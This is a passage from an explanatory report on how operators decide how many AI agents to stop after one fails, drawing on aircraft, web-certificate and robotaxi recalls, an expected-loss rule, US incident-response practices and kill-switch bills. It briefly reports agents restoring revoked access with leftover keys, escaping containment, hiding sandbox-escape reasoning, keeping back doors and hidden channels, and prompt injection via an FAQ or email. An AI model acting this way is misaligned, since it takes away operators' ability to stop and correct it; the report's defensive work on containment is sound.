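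An operator has even less control over agents on other companies' systems. If the coordinator had hired a supplier's agent to check addresses, the database's owner could cancel that agent's access, but only the supplier could stop the agent or clear its memory. Griffiths and Wade made no attempt in their design to stop authorised users from copying what they had read or passing it on. An agent that summarises documents makes copies as part of its normal work, so the other company may keep the information, and any bad instruction in it, long after the agent's access ends.

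Open weights, which a developer publishes for anyone to download, are the hardest to withdraw. Anthropic could switch off Fable because it ran only on Anthropic's computers and those of its cloud partners. A developer ordered to withdraw an open-weight model can remove the download page and warn users, but existing copies will still run, and so will models that others have fine-tuned from them. Each operator has to find and stop its own copies, including any inside products it bought. Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that reproduced Fable's exploit in Anthropic's tests, and its developer, Moonshot AI, has generally published the weights of models in the Kimi family.

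## How recalls of aircraft, certificates and robotaxis were scoped

Aviation regulators, certificate issuers and robotaxi companies have had to decide how many aircraft, certificates or vehicles to withdraw after finding a fault in one. They keep detailed records and often have to publish their decisions, so outsiders can compare what they withdrew with what turned out to be wrong.

### Two groups of airliners

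On 5 January 2024 a Boeing 737-9 flown by Alaska Airlines lost a door plug about six minutes after leaving Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening in the fuselage where some airlines have an emergency exit. Eight people had minor injuries. Alaska grounded its own 737-9s immediately. The next day, before anyone knew why the plug had come off, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded every 737-9 with such a plug. The FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2024-02-51* (2024) explained that the same danger was likely to exist in other aircraft of that design. The order covered about 171 aircraft, according to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024).

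The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, later found that four bolts had been missing since before delivery. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) explains that Boeing's workers had opened the plug during manufacture so that others could repair some rivets. Nobody made the record that Boeing's procedures required, so no inspector checked the plug after workers closed it. Boeing's paperwork could not have shown which other aircraft were at risk, because a plug opened without a record would look the same on paper as one that nobody had opened, so the only way to find out was to inspect every aircraft.

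The FAA first estimated that an inspection would take four to eight hours, but the aircraft stayed on the ground for 18 days before the agency approved a final procedure. Boeing had to revise its instructions, and the FAA wanted to review the results of 40 inspections first. Airlines then moved quickly and had inspected all but four of the aircraft by 31 January. Each aircraft could fly again as soon as it passed. The NTSB reports that every aircraft inspected had its bolts.

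During the grounding, Alaska parked 65 aircraft and cancelled 110 to 150 flights a day, FlightGlobal reported. Alaska Air Group (2024) received an initial $162 million in compensation from Boeing, and United Airlines blamed the grounding for a quarterly loss of $124 million (Fortune, 2024). In hindsight, the FAA had stopped about 170 sound aircraft because of one bad one. The decision was still reasonable, because Boeing had struggled for at least ten years to get workers to follow its procedure for removing parts, and a second aircraft with missing bolts was quite possible. Much of the cost came from the time it took to agree on how to inspect the aircraft.

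The FAA limited the grounding to the 737-9, although an older model, the 737-900ER, has an identical plug. Fifteen days later, the FAA's *Boeing 737-900ER Mid-Cabin Door Plug Inspection* (2024) only encouraged airlines to inspect the bolts on the older model. According to the NTSB, every 737-900ER in service was old enough that mechanics should already have opened and inspected its plugs at least once. If the design had been at fault, the grounding would have left the 737-900ERs flying with the same defect.

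In the Airbus case, engineers identified the suspect part before anyone stopped the fleet. On 30 October 2025, the nose of a JetBlue A320 dropped slightly without a command from the pilots. Airbus (2025) concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls need. The suspect part was a computer that controls the elevators and ailerons, running software version L104. The EU's aviation regulator, EASA (2026), states that a software update had introduced the weakness.

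On 28 November, EASA issued an emergency order, *AD 2025-0268-E* (2025), that applied to dozens of models in the A320 family, whatever their serial number. Airlines had to modify only the aircraft that had L104. They could keep flying the others but were prohibited from installing L104 in them. About 6,000 aircraft needed work (ch-aviation, *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*, 2025).

The repair was to reinstall the previous software version, L103+. According to AeroMorning, Airbus estimated that this would take about three hours per aircraft, and airlines could fly an unrepaired aircraft to a workshop without passengers. Some older aircraft needed a different computer instead of a software change. The order took effect at 23:59 UTC on 29 November, according to FLYER (2025), so airlines had roughly a day to do much of the work between flights. Airbus soon reported that the work was nearly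 finished.

Even these records needed some correction. EASA's *AD 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency order, clarified which aircraft configurations were affected, and allowed airlines to fit other suitable computers. Being this precise also took time. Passengers flew on aircraft with L104 for four weeks after the JetBlue incident, whereas the FAA had grounded the 737-9s within a day. The wait would have been much harder to defend if a second A320 had pitched down more violently in November.

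### Web certificates and their deadlines

A website's certificate lets a browser check that it has reached the real site. Certificate authorities issue certificates after checking that the applicant controls the site's domain name. The CA/Browser Forum, a body of certificate authorities and browser makers, sets rules for revoking them. An authority that discovers it issued a certificate improperly must revoke it within 24 hours for some faults and five days for others.

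The deadlines exist because an authority has reasons to delay. Its customers dislike replacing certificates at short notice, while much of the risk from an impostor falls on visitors to the site, who probably never hear about the fault. Browser makers can also easily check whether an authority met a fixed deadline, without judging its excuses. They can punish an authority by refusing to trust its certificates, as Google announced in June 2024 that Chrome would do to Entrust. *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024) notes that many of Entrust's failures had been late revocations. But a fixed deadline treats every faulty certificate alike, including those very unlikely to harm anyone.

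In 2020, Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free certificates, found a bug in how it checked CAA records. Domain owners can publish these records to name the authorities allowed to issue certificates for their domains. Let's Encrypt was supposed to check them shortly before issuing a certificate, but when a certificate covered several domains, the bug could make the software check only one. Staff confirmed the bug at 03:08 UTC on 29 February and stopped issuing certificates two minutes later, according to the account quoted by AusCERT (2020). They had fixed it by 05:22 and resumed issuing.

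Let's Encrypt (2020) counted 3,048,289 valid certificates, 2.6% of its active total, for which it might have skipped a check. It had until 03:00 UTC on 5 March to revoke them. As the deadline approached, many sites had not replaced theirs, and their visitors would have seen error messages if the certificates had been revoked. *2020.02.29 CAA Rechecking Bug* (2020) announced that Let's Encrypt would revoke 1,706,505 certificates that sites had already replaced, along with 445 for domains whose CAA records prohibited it from issuing them. Let's Encrypt left about 1.34 million in force and planned to revoke more of them once it was confident that this would not cause needless disruption.

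The 445 certificates most likely to be a real problem made up about one in 7,000 of the total. Revoking the rest would have done little to stop a serious attacker because, as the security researcher Helme (2020) pointed out, revocation fails against someone who controls the victim's network connection, even though ordinary visitors still see the errors. Let's Encrypt's certificates last only 90 days, so the last of the faulty ones would expire by the end of May anyway. Leaving them was sensible, but it broke the rule. Let's Encrypt first titled its report on Mozilla's public tracker as a request for exemption, and the title later became "Incomplete revocation".

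In July 2024 DigiCert, a commercial certificate authority, faced a shorter deadline over a smaller fault. It sometimes checked that customers controlled a domain by asking them to add a random value to the domain's public records. In some cases the value had to start with an underscore, to distinguish it from ordinary website names. A system update in August 2019 had left the underscore out, which affected about 0.4% of the relevant checks, according to INCIBE's *DigiCert revokes SSL/TLS certificates due to domain validation failure* (2024). Most of the customers presumably did control their domains, but the rules did not allow DigiCert to assume so.

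On 29 July DigiCert told customers that it would revoke their certificates within 24 hours. The next day, DigiCert (2024) acknowledged that some of them ran critical infrastructure and could not replace their certificates in time without interrupting services. Alegeus Technologies, a company in the health industry, went to court. A judge granted it a temporary restraining order about 20 hours after it received the notice, according to the timeline in the CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with TROs* (2025). The order prevented DigiCert from revoking Alegeus's certificates until the court could consider the case more fully.

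DigiCert then extended the deadline to 120 hours for everyone. In its delayed-revocation report (DigiCert, 2024), the company attributes the extension to discussions with browser makers and others about the likely damage. The court order protected only one customer, so it cannot fully explain the extension. By the evening of 3 August, DigiCert had revoked every affected certificate it had identified, 83,267 according to BTW Media.

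DigiCert could produce an exact list of the affected certificates from its records within hours. The delay came from customers who did not know where they had installed their certificates or had no automatic way to replace them. Let's Encrypt faced a similar problem on a larger scale, but it separated the certificates by risk and by whether anyone still needed them. DigiCert gave all its customers more time, including any whose certificates an impostor might have held. But it eventually revoked them all, so browser makers did not have to trust its judgement about which ones were harmless.

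### Robotaxis

A robotaxi company is much like an operator of AI agents. Its cars run the same driving system, and the company can usually update or stop them remotely.

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car also hit her, then dragged her along the road as it tried to pull over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later suspended the company's driverless cars with immediate effect, partly because it said Cruise had misrepresented information about the safety of its technology. Cruise then paused driverless operations in every city where it ran them.

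After some collisions, Cruise's crash-detection software could make a car pull over when it should have stayed still. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) listed 950 units and estimated that all of them had the defect. Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* reported that Cruise thought a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles. By 7 November, Cruise had sent a correction over the air to its test cars with human supervisors, according to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2023). The driverless cars were to receive it before they returned to service.

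A software repair alone would not have required such a long stop. Earlier that year, after one of its cars ran into the back of a bus, Cruise had corrected the fault by updating every vehicle on 25 March (Cruise, 2023). After the October crash, regulators had to decide whether to believe the company about its other software. NHTSA was also already looking into reports of Cruise cars driving too close to pedestrians. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, before the driverless service had resumed.

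Waymo kept its cars running through two later recalls. A recall here is a legal notice of a defect and doesn't necessarily take any vehicle off the road. The first recall came after Waymo cars slowed or stopped for school buses with flashing lights, then drove on too early. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases, including one in which a student was still in the road (Michigan Public, 2025). Waymo sent out new software on 17 November 2025, and every affected car had it by the time Waymo filed its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) on 10 December. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) puts the number of affected cars at 3,067. It also says the recall removed them from the road, which doesn't match Waymo's description of the remedy.

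The update may not have fully worked. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the school district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated its software. Some of these may have happened before the cars received the 17 November version. The district asked Waymo to stop driving around schools when pupils arrive and leave. This would have prevented most of the danger whether or not the new software worked, while the cars continued to operate elsewhere.

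In the second case, Waymo restricted where its cars could drive, much as an operator might withdraw a single permission from its AI agents. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car slowed for a flooded road in San Antonio and then drove into the water. By the end of the day all 3,791 affected cars had updated maps and tighter limits on driving in bad weather, according to NHTSA (2026). Waymo also limited access to faster roads where flash floods were likely, as Transport Topics' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* reported. Waymo was still developing a permanent fix in May.

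### What decided the scope

| Case | What the covered units shared | Was the cause known when the company or regulator acted? | What happened to the units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737-9 | A door plug | No | All 171 stopped until inspected |
| Airbus A320 family | Software version L104 | Yes | About 6,000 needed the repair before flying again |
| Let's Encrypt | A check that the software may have skipped | Yes | 56% revoked by the deadline, the rest left |
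| DigiCert | A faulty check of domain control | Yes | All 83,267 revoked, four days late |
| Cruise | A driving system and the company behind it | Partly | All driverless cars stopped |
| Waymo, school buses | A driving system | Yes, according to Waymo | Updated while in service |
| Waymo, floods | A driving system | Partly | Kept in service with restrictions |

Good configuration records let Airbus and the two certificate authorities leave most of their sound aircraft and certificates alone. EASA could exempt an A320 because a part number showed which computer it had. The FAA knew which aircraft had a door plug but had no record of the event that made one of them dangerous, so it had to ground the whole group. Its decision on the 737-900ER shows that maintenance history can narrow the scope even when the design is identical.

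At both Cruise and Waymo, the fault was in software that every affected car ran, so configuration records could not distinguish one affected car from another. The cases differed in whether regulators were willing to rely on the company's account while its cars stayed on the road. In California, regulators no longer trusted Cruise. But a Cruise car had also seriously injured someone, whereas the flooded Waymo was empty and the school-bus cases were near misses. Severity may therefore explain part of the difference, but there are too few cases to show how much.

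### Where agents are different

An airliner has a certified configuration, a detailed design that a regulator has approved. When the 737-9s returned to service, the FAA (2024) could state that the inspected plugs complied with the original design and that this design was safe. An operator of AI agents has no approved design to check against. It can confirm that an agent has the same weights, prompt and files as last week, but the only evidence that last week's agent was sound is the operator's own testing and experience. Airbus could go back to the older L103+ because regulators accepted it and airlines could still install it, but an operator of agents may find that the model supplier has retired the version it wants.

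An inspector can see whether a bolt is in place, and the result doesn't depend on how the aircraft was recently used. Some aircraft faults do depend on the surroundings. The A320 fault depended on solar radiation, but radiation doesn't adapt to the aircraft, whereas an attacker can keep writing new text until an agent fails. An agent may also pass a test and fail it an hour later because a colleague has edited a shared file. The school-bus fault is more like an agent's, since the same car didn't necessarily make the error at every bus. The disputed incidents in November show how hard it is to confirm that such a fault is gone.

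Certificates are much easier to replace than models. A new certificate does the same job as the old one, so the CA/Browser Forum can set one deadline for every site without knowing what the site does. A new model may behave differently, and an operator that had to replace one within 24 hours could introduce a new fault while removing the old one. The operator would find it easier to meet a short deadline for withdrawing a dangerous permission.

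Unlike faulty aircraft and certificates, agents can also act to stay in use. EASA prohibited airlines from installing L104 again because a mechanic might fit a computer from the stores. An A320 could not install one by itself. Agents can restore access that an operator has removed. In July 2026, agents running on a second OpenAI model did this with keys that earlier agents had left behind. An operator planning a recall of agents therefore needs a list of the suspect agents and a list of the files, credentials and programs they have created or changed.

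## Deciding how many related agents to stop

After one agent fails, the operator has to choose which related agents to stop before knowing which of them are faulty. Stopping a sound agent wastes its work, but leaving a faulty one running risks a second failure.

### A rule for one group

The simplest approach compares two amounts of money. The operator should stop a group of agents if

p × h × L > C

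p is the probability that the cause of the failure reaches the group, and h is the probability that, if it does, the group does harm before the operator diagnoses the fault. L is the loss from that harm, and C is the cost of stopping the group until the fault is diagnosed. The left-hand side is the expected loss, meaning the average loss over many similar situations.

In the hypothetical fleet of 40, an agent in group A has deleted customer records and the firm has stopped it. Suppose that diagnosis will take two days, that a group with the fault has a 0.1 chance of doing harm in that time, and that stopping a group for two days costs $40,000. With the probabilities the firm estimated before its replay tests, the rule gives these results:

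| Group | p | Expected loss if L is $5 million | Decision | Expected loss if L is $1 million | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of A | 0.51 | $255,000 | Stop | $51,000 | Stop |
| B | 0.21 | $105,000 | Stop | $21,000 | Keep running |
| C | 0.31 | $155,000 | Stop | $31,000 | Keep running |
| D | 0.01 | $5,000 | Keep running | $1,000 | Keep running |

Dividing C by h × L gives the lowest probability worth acting on, which is 0.08 for the larger loss and 0.40 for the smaller one. The fault probably doesn't reach group B, but the probability that it does is 0.21, so the firm should stop the group when $5 million is at stake.

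The firm can apply the rule again after each test. If the replay reproduces the failure in C but not in B, that points to the instruction file R as the cause. The expected loss from B drops to about $11,000, so the firm should release it, while the expected loss from C rises to about $440,000, so C stays stopped. If the failure recurs in neither group, the expected losses fall only to about $49,000 for B and $74,000 for C, which is still more than the cost of stopping them. A second clean run in each group would lower the probabilities for B and C to 0.04 and 0.06, and the firm could then release both, provided the replay includes whatever triggered the failure.

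The firm's estimate of h is the least reliable number here, but a rough estimate is enough. At a loss of $5 million, stopping B is worthwhile if h is above about 0.04, and stopping D is worthwhile only if h is above 0.8. If the firm estimates h at 0.1, the true value could be half or twice that without changing any decision in that column.

The time needed for diagnosis has little effect on the decision when it is short. A 10% chance of harm in two days is about 5% a day, and stopping a group costs $20,000 a day, so doubling a short diagnosis roughly doubles both sides of the rule. But if the group can cause the loss only once, B's expected loss can never exceed 0.21 × $5 million, or $1.05 million, and the cost of keeping B stopped passes that figure after 53 days. A firm that expects a very long investigation therefore needs something cheaper than a full stop.

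Deletions are 5% of the work, so withdrawing the permission to delete costs about $2,000 a group. Suppose this prevents 80% of the expected loss. Withdrawing the permission from group D saves $4,000 on average, so even D is worth including. Group C would still have an expected loss of $31,000, less than the extra $38,000 a full stop would cost. The firm would withdraw the permission from all four groups and fully stop only the rest of A, where $51,000 of expected loss remains.

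### Where the rule needs care

*Irreversible harm.* L may be little more than a few hours of staff time if the firm can restore deleted records from a backup, but a backup won't help if an agent has published them. Rare disasters can also account for most of the average loss. Suppose a failure costs $1 million in 98% of cases and $200 million in the other 2%. The average is $4.98 million, so the firm should stop B and C. If it used the typical loss of $1 million instead, it would keep both running.

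Even with the correct average, the rule can be too lenient. A firm that would go bankrupt after losing $200 million can't make up for that with savings in other months. The chance that group B causes such a loss is 0.21 × 0.1 × 0.02, or about one in 2,400. The firm can't rely on the rule to decide whether to accept that risk. Irreversibility is still no reason to ignore p and h, because nearly any agent with email access could do something irreversible.

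The rule treats the cost of stopping each group as separate, so it can underestimate the cost of stopping groups that back each other up. Suppose that B and C both answer urgent customer requests and either can cover for the other. Stopping either one alone costs $40,000, but stopping both costs $300,000 because nobody answers the requests.

| Groups stopped | Cost of stopping | Expected loss from B and C | Total |
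|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $260,000 | $260,000 |
| B only | $40,000 | $155,000 | $195,000 |
| C only | $40,000 | $105,000 | $145,000 |
| Both | $300,000 | $0 | $300,000 |

If the firm applied the rule to each group separately, it would stop both B and C, which is the most expensive choice. Its best choice is to stop C and keep B running. A similar problem arises if one group checks another's work, because stopping the checkers makes the other group more dangerous.

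*Unknown causes.* The probabilities of the firm's four possible causes add up to 1, so a cause that nobody has thought of gets no probability. Suppose that half of all such causes would reach every group. If the firm gives unknown causes a total probability of 0.10, group D's probability rises from 0.01 to about 0.06, and D can keep running. If the firm gives them 0.20, D's probability rises to about 0.11, and the firm should stop it. The decision changes when unknown causes have a total probability of about one in seven. A firm with good records and a familiar kind of failure could reasonably choose a lower figure than that, but a firm that has never seen anything like the failure probably couldn't.

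### Stopping only the agent at fault

The strongest argument for a narrow shutdown is that many failures are local and wide shutdowns are expensive. If the loss at stake is $1 million, stopping B and C costs $80,000 and prevents an expected loss of $52,000, so the firm would lose $28,000 on average each time. With 50 such failures a year, it would lose $1.4 million. Staff who had seen dozens of needless shutdowns might also hesitate to report the next failure.

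The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) warns of "excessive system-wide suspension" when an operator can't tell how far a fault has spread. It recommends containing the fault at the smallest possible unit, such as by switching a model or cutting off one faulty external service, so that unaffected parts keep working. In one invented scenario, an attacker hides an instruction in an FAQ, and a call centre's AI starts promising free returns. The company can't find the cause and suspends its use of AI. In the better version, software detects the altered text and switches to a backup copy, so the service continues.

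The scenario shows what good monitoring could achieve, but it isn't evidence that such monitoring works. The Japan AI Safety Institute's longer-term plan relies on an AI "incident judge" to infer the cause and choose the smallest containment. If the judge runs on the same model as the failed agent, it may miss the same things. The institute also recognises that operators can underestimate the scope as well as overestimate it, so its argument for a narrow stop is strongest when the operator can see which parts each agent used.

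In the TechRadar article, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga similarly recommends giving every agent its own limited, short-lived credential, so that the operator can revoke it without affecting other agents. Participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop also discussed containment based on what an agent is authorised to do. As ExecutiveGov reports, they were concerned that isolating one machine may not stop an agent that can reach many tools and services.

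Separate credentials are useful because they make it easier to stop a chosen agent, though companies that sell such controls have an interest in recommending them. The operator still has to decide which agents to stop. Because separate credentials lower C, they can justify stopping more agents.

### Pausing similar agents

The US practices of October 2026 take a middle position. NIST, the NSA and CISA wrote them for "super intelligence", which is a broader term than it sounds. An executive order had told federal agencies to use it instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official writing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

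The practices concern "control incidents", in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise the operator's rules or safeguards. According to the National Law Review, the operator should then automatically shut down the runs involved and pause similar agents. It should also revoke any credentials the agents accessed, rebuild compromised environments, and remove back doors and hidden communication channels. Clubic, a French technology site, adds that, depending on the severity of the incident, the operator should pause the training or testing of similar agents while it strengthens its protections.

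This advice suits AI laboratories especially well. According to The Vanguard USA, CISA mainly had in mind unreleased, cutting-edge agents with reduced safeguards. A laboratory may run thousands of copies of one such model on similar tasks, so a fault in one copy very likely affects the rest. Pausing a test delays research but doesn't cut off customers. With p close to 1 and a low C, a pause would also be the right choice under the rule.

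A company that uses agents in its daily work has to decide for itself what "similar" means. In the fleet of 40, it could mean the same model, the same instruction file or the same hosting platform. The company could count only the similarities whose p is above its threshold. That gives A, B and C before the replay, and A and C after it if the failure recurs only in C.

The agencies' definition also excludes actions that an attacker caused through a planted instruction or a deliberately corrupted model, which the agencies count as instructed. This distinction makes sense for research into why models misbehave, but it helps little in the first hour of an incident, when the operator may not know whether there was an attacker. The firm should base its initial stop on the possible harm and classify the incident later.

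### The case for stopping a whole class

A wide precautionary shutdown stops every agent of some class, such as all those on one model, until the operator knows the cause. The argument for it has three premises:

1. The cause is probably something the agents share.
2. The other agents may do harm before anyone can diagnose the fault.
3. Stopping them is cheap, and the operator can start them again later.

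If all three hold, waiting for proof seems reckless. The argument is strongest when the operator can't estimate p, because a narrow shutdown then relies on a guess about which agents are safe. The grounding of the Boeing 737-9s followed this logic, as did OpenAI's September pause, which came after narrower measures had failed.

The first premise is stronger than it needs to be. Stopping group B is worthwhile at a probability of 0.21, long before a shared cause becomes probable. But the premise doesn't establish that the cause reaches the whole class. If the firm learned for certain that the cause was shared, the probabilities would rise to 0.41 for B and 0.61 for C, but only to 0.02 for D, because D has neither of the main suspected causes. The expected loss from D would be about $10,000, and keeping it running would still be right.

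The evidence from Bhardwaj and colleagues that two agents on one model usually fail together should also be read with care, because both agents worked on the same missions. Agents that share a model but do different work may all have the fault while only a few receive the input that triggers it. For those agents p is high but h is low, and the firm can keep h low by not giving them the dangerous kind of task.

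MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* supports the second premise. It reports that participants in the NIST workshop warned that agent failures may develop faster than people can respond. However, a very fast failure can weaken the case for a shutdown that people have to order. If the agents in group B would do all their damage within a minute, stopping them an hour later prevents none of it, so h should include only harm that would happen after the stop takes effect.

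Fast failures are a better argument for automatic pauses. At $20,000 a day, pausing a group for ten minutes costs about $140. Pausing B, C and D after a severe alarm would cost about $420 and give someone time to look at the first failure. That is a small price if most of the danger comes in the first few minutes, but the software must let agents finish actions that would do damage if stopped halfway.

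The third premise is the one most likely to be false outside a laboratory. When CISA (2026) announced the Five Eyes guidance on agents in May, it noted that organisations increasingly use agents in mission-critical environments. Suppose that group C schedules hospital appointments and that stopping it for two days would cost $400,000 in delayed care and emergency staffing. Before the replay, the expected loss from leaving it running is $155,000, which no longer justifies a stop. A replay that implicates R raises the expected loss to $440,000, which only just justifies one.

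The operator can change this calculation before anything goes wrong. If trained staff could take over the scheduling for $100,000, stopping C would be worthwhile at once. The Five Eyes guidance, as TinyFish quotes it, advises organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment of risk ahead of efficiency. An essential service might therefore keep enough people who can still do the work by hand. This costs money every month, even if no agent ever fails.

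Restarting agents can also be difficult, because they return to a queue of unfinished work and some of their information may be out of date. An operator that stops them carelessly may lose the working contexts it needs to diagnose the failure. The October practices therefore recommend preserving models, environments and logs to the extent an investigation requires.

### An attacker who wants the shutdown

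If one failure reliably stops a large part of the fleet, an attacker can stop that part by making a single agent fail. In the example, one malicious email could lead the firm to stop A, B and C at a cost of about $120,000. An attacker who did this every week would cost the firm more than $6 million a year without finding a fault that the agents share.

If the firm learned from experience that nine in ten failures were local, and the other causes kept their relative probabilities, B would fall to 0.04 and C to 0.06. The firm would then keep both running after the next failure. But an attacker could exploit that too, by causing a series of harmless local failures and then using a real shared fault once the firm had stopped reacting.

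Requiring two failures before a wide stop would help more against accidents than against attackers, who can send two emails. Attackers gain less from causing a false alarm if the firm's response is cheaper. If the firm blocks the suspicious email across the fleet and requires human approval for deletions, a false alarm costs it perhaps a few thousand dollars. It can reserve the full stop for cases where the agents could do serious damage by other means.

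If an agent may have failed because of an attack, the firm may still need to stop related agents. An email that fooled one agent may fool others, and the attacker may already have sent it to them. The firm should find out which other agents received it before deciding that the cause was local.

### Starting wide or starting narrow

An operator can stop many agents at first and release them as evidence comes in, or stop a few and add others if the evidence gets worse. Suppose that the firm will have its replay result after one day of the two-day diagnosis. From then on it can apply the same rule to the same evidence, so if no harm has occurred, it should reach the same decisions whichever way it began. The difference lies in the first day:

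| Loss if a faulty group does harm | Cost of stopping B and C for the first day | Expected loss from running both for the first day |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $40,000 | $130,000 |
| $1 million | $40,000 | $26,000 |

It is better to start with a wide revocation if the possible loss is large, and a narrow one otherwise. Quicker tests make the choice less important. If the replay took an hour, choosing correctly would save the firm less than $4,000 on average.

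Operators don't always reconsider the scope of a stop when they should. An operator that stops only a few agents at first may learn that this was wrong only from the next failure, as OpenAI did after restarting its tests in July 2026. If it stops many, the stopped agents produce no new evidence, so somebody has to test them. They may wait a long time for an agreed test, as the 737-9s did.

A wide stop therefore works best with an expiry time and a test the firm has prepared in advance. For example, the firm could stop B and C for 24 hours and require a new decision, informed by the replay results, to extend the stop. It could also keep one agent in each group working without permission to delete, which would provide some evidence from ordinary tasks at much lower risk.

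Saul (2026) advises operators to draw up a containment decision tree before an incident. The tree should show what they can isolate without breaking production and how much they could lose by doing nothing. These are rough versions of C and p × h × L. Even rough figures would be more useful than arguing about them during an emergency, when those responsible for the agents' work and those responsible for security are likely to disagree.

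### Conditions for restarting

Under the October practices, as the National Law Review summarises them, an operator should do the following before its agents resume work:

- rebuild them from verified versions of the model weights, harness code, machine images and tool settings
- patch or report any vulnerability that the agent exploited
- check that the monitors, logs, network restrictions, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms work
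- check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident
- record the decision to restart and the remaining risk, and write a report on what happened.

The Vanguard USA adds that training, testing or deployment should resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. The practices also recommend stopping agents when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it, so a monitor that stays broken is a reason to keep them stopped.

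These conditions are more about containment than cause, so an operator could meet them without ever finding out why the agent failed. A class-wide shutdown, by contrast, lasts until the cause is known. Using these conditions instead is a sensible compromise when diagnosis would take months, because strong containment lowers both h and L even if p stays the same. But this relies heavily on containment, which capable agents have got past before.

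Rebuilding from verified versions can restore a fault, because verification confirms that the weights or files are the ones the operator intended to use but gives little evidence that they are sound. If a careless colleague added the bad line to R through the normal approval process, the verified copy of R contains it too. The firm in the example should correct the file, clear any notes that repeat the line, and then run the replay again in A and C.

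An organisation can check a shutdown mechanism only by using it. Homeland Security Newswire proposes "stand-down drills", in which an organisation orders agents to stop, then confirms that they have ceased all activity and can no longer reach any system. An agent that agrees to stop but can still use its tools fails the drill. The drill should include agents working as a team, because stopping one agent may not stop another to which it has passed the task.

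If the incident happened during training, the practices recommend "training-safe recovery", meaning that the fix should neither encourage the behaviour that led to the incident nor make that behaviour harder to detect next time. For example, if a developer penalised a model whenever its written reasoning mentioned breaking out of a sandbox, the model might learn to leave that out of its reasoning and still break out.

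Agents that the firm stopped only as a precaution may need less work. After a replay clears group B, rebuilding all ten of its agents could cost more than the remaining risk of $11,000. The firm could reasonably check B's monitors and permissions, restart one or two agents, and then return the rest to service. Group A contains the agent that failed and needs the full procedure.

### Who may decide

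The operator usually knows most about what its agents do and what stopping them would disrupt. It can also act fastest, if someone on duty has the authority. The October practices leave the decision to restart to senior leaders, but waiting for them before stopping anything would defeat the purpose of an emergency stop. A needless stop of an hour is usually easy to correct, so monitors and junior staff can have the power to order stops.

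However, an operator doesn't bear all the losses. If $4 million of a $5 million loss would fall on customers and strangers who couldn't recover it, the firm's own L is $1 million, and it has a financial reason to keep B and C running, even though it should stop both when everyone's losses are counted. According to the TechRadar article, four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 real incidents between July and October 2026, and about half of them reached an outside party.

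A model provider can see failures across many customers. If three operators each see one strange deletion, each might blame a local cause, while the provider could see that all three happened on the same day after the same update. But the provider can't easily tell which customers use the model for something essential. When the fault isn't too dangerous, it can warn customers, offer an earlier version and let them decide. If it withdraws the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 after a government order, every customer has to stop or switch, however much that harms them.

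When the possible harm falls mainly on people outside the company, governments have the best claim to decide how many agents to stop. In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026. According to Congress's official record, the bill would require certain companies to maintain the technical capability to shut down certain technology.

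Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill that would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days after enactment to write rules for AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If an operator offers such a system to others, the rules would apply only if the system earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. After consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, Homeland Security could order a company to slow down or shut down a system. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

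The strongest argument for the bill is that a company may be unable to stop its own system when it needs to. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu points out that no law guarantees that companies can do this. Another argues that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers in higher-stakes markets. Requiring companies to maintain a working way to stop their agents seems easier to defend than giving someone the power to order a stop, because the operator can stop as many agents as the evidence justifies.

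A government order would probably come too late to set the initial scope of a revocation, because an agent can do its damage in minutes and a report might arrive two weeks later. An order could still matter if a fault persists or a company refuses to act. It would tend to be broad, since it would apply to a whole system with many customers. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern about business continuity, which is greatest for companies that have no tested substitute.

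The bill may not cover the Hugging Face attack that prompted it. According to Broadband Breakfast, it covers only incidents outside structured testing and systems offered to third parties, whereas OpenAI was testing an unreleased model. The revenue test could also exclude a capable new model that earned nothing in the previous year.

As of 26 November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu hoped to pass it before that Congress ended on 3 January 2027. If he fails, supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Lieu will also chair the House Democratic caucus by then. The bill would normally still need the signature of President Trump, who in September dismissed AI leaders' calls for a slowdown.

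WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that a rival proposal, the Frontier Act, would give a similar power to the commerce secretary. The secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". That threshold is much higher than the one a firm would use for its own agents. A fault that deletes one company's customer records would almost certainly fall below it, so the firm would still decide what to do about groups B and C.
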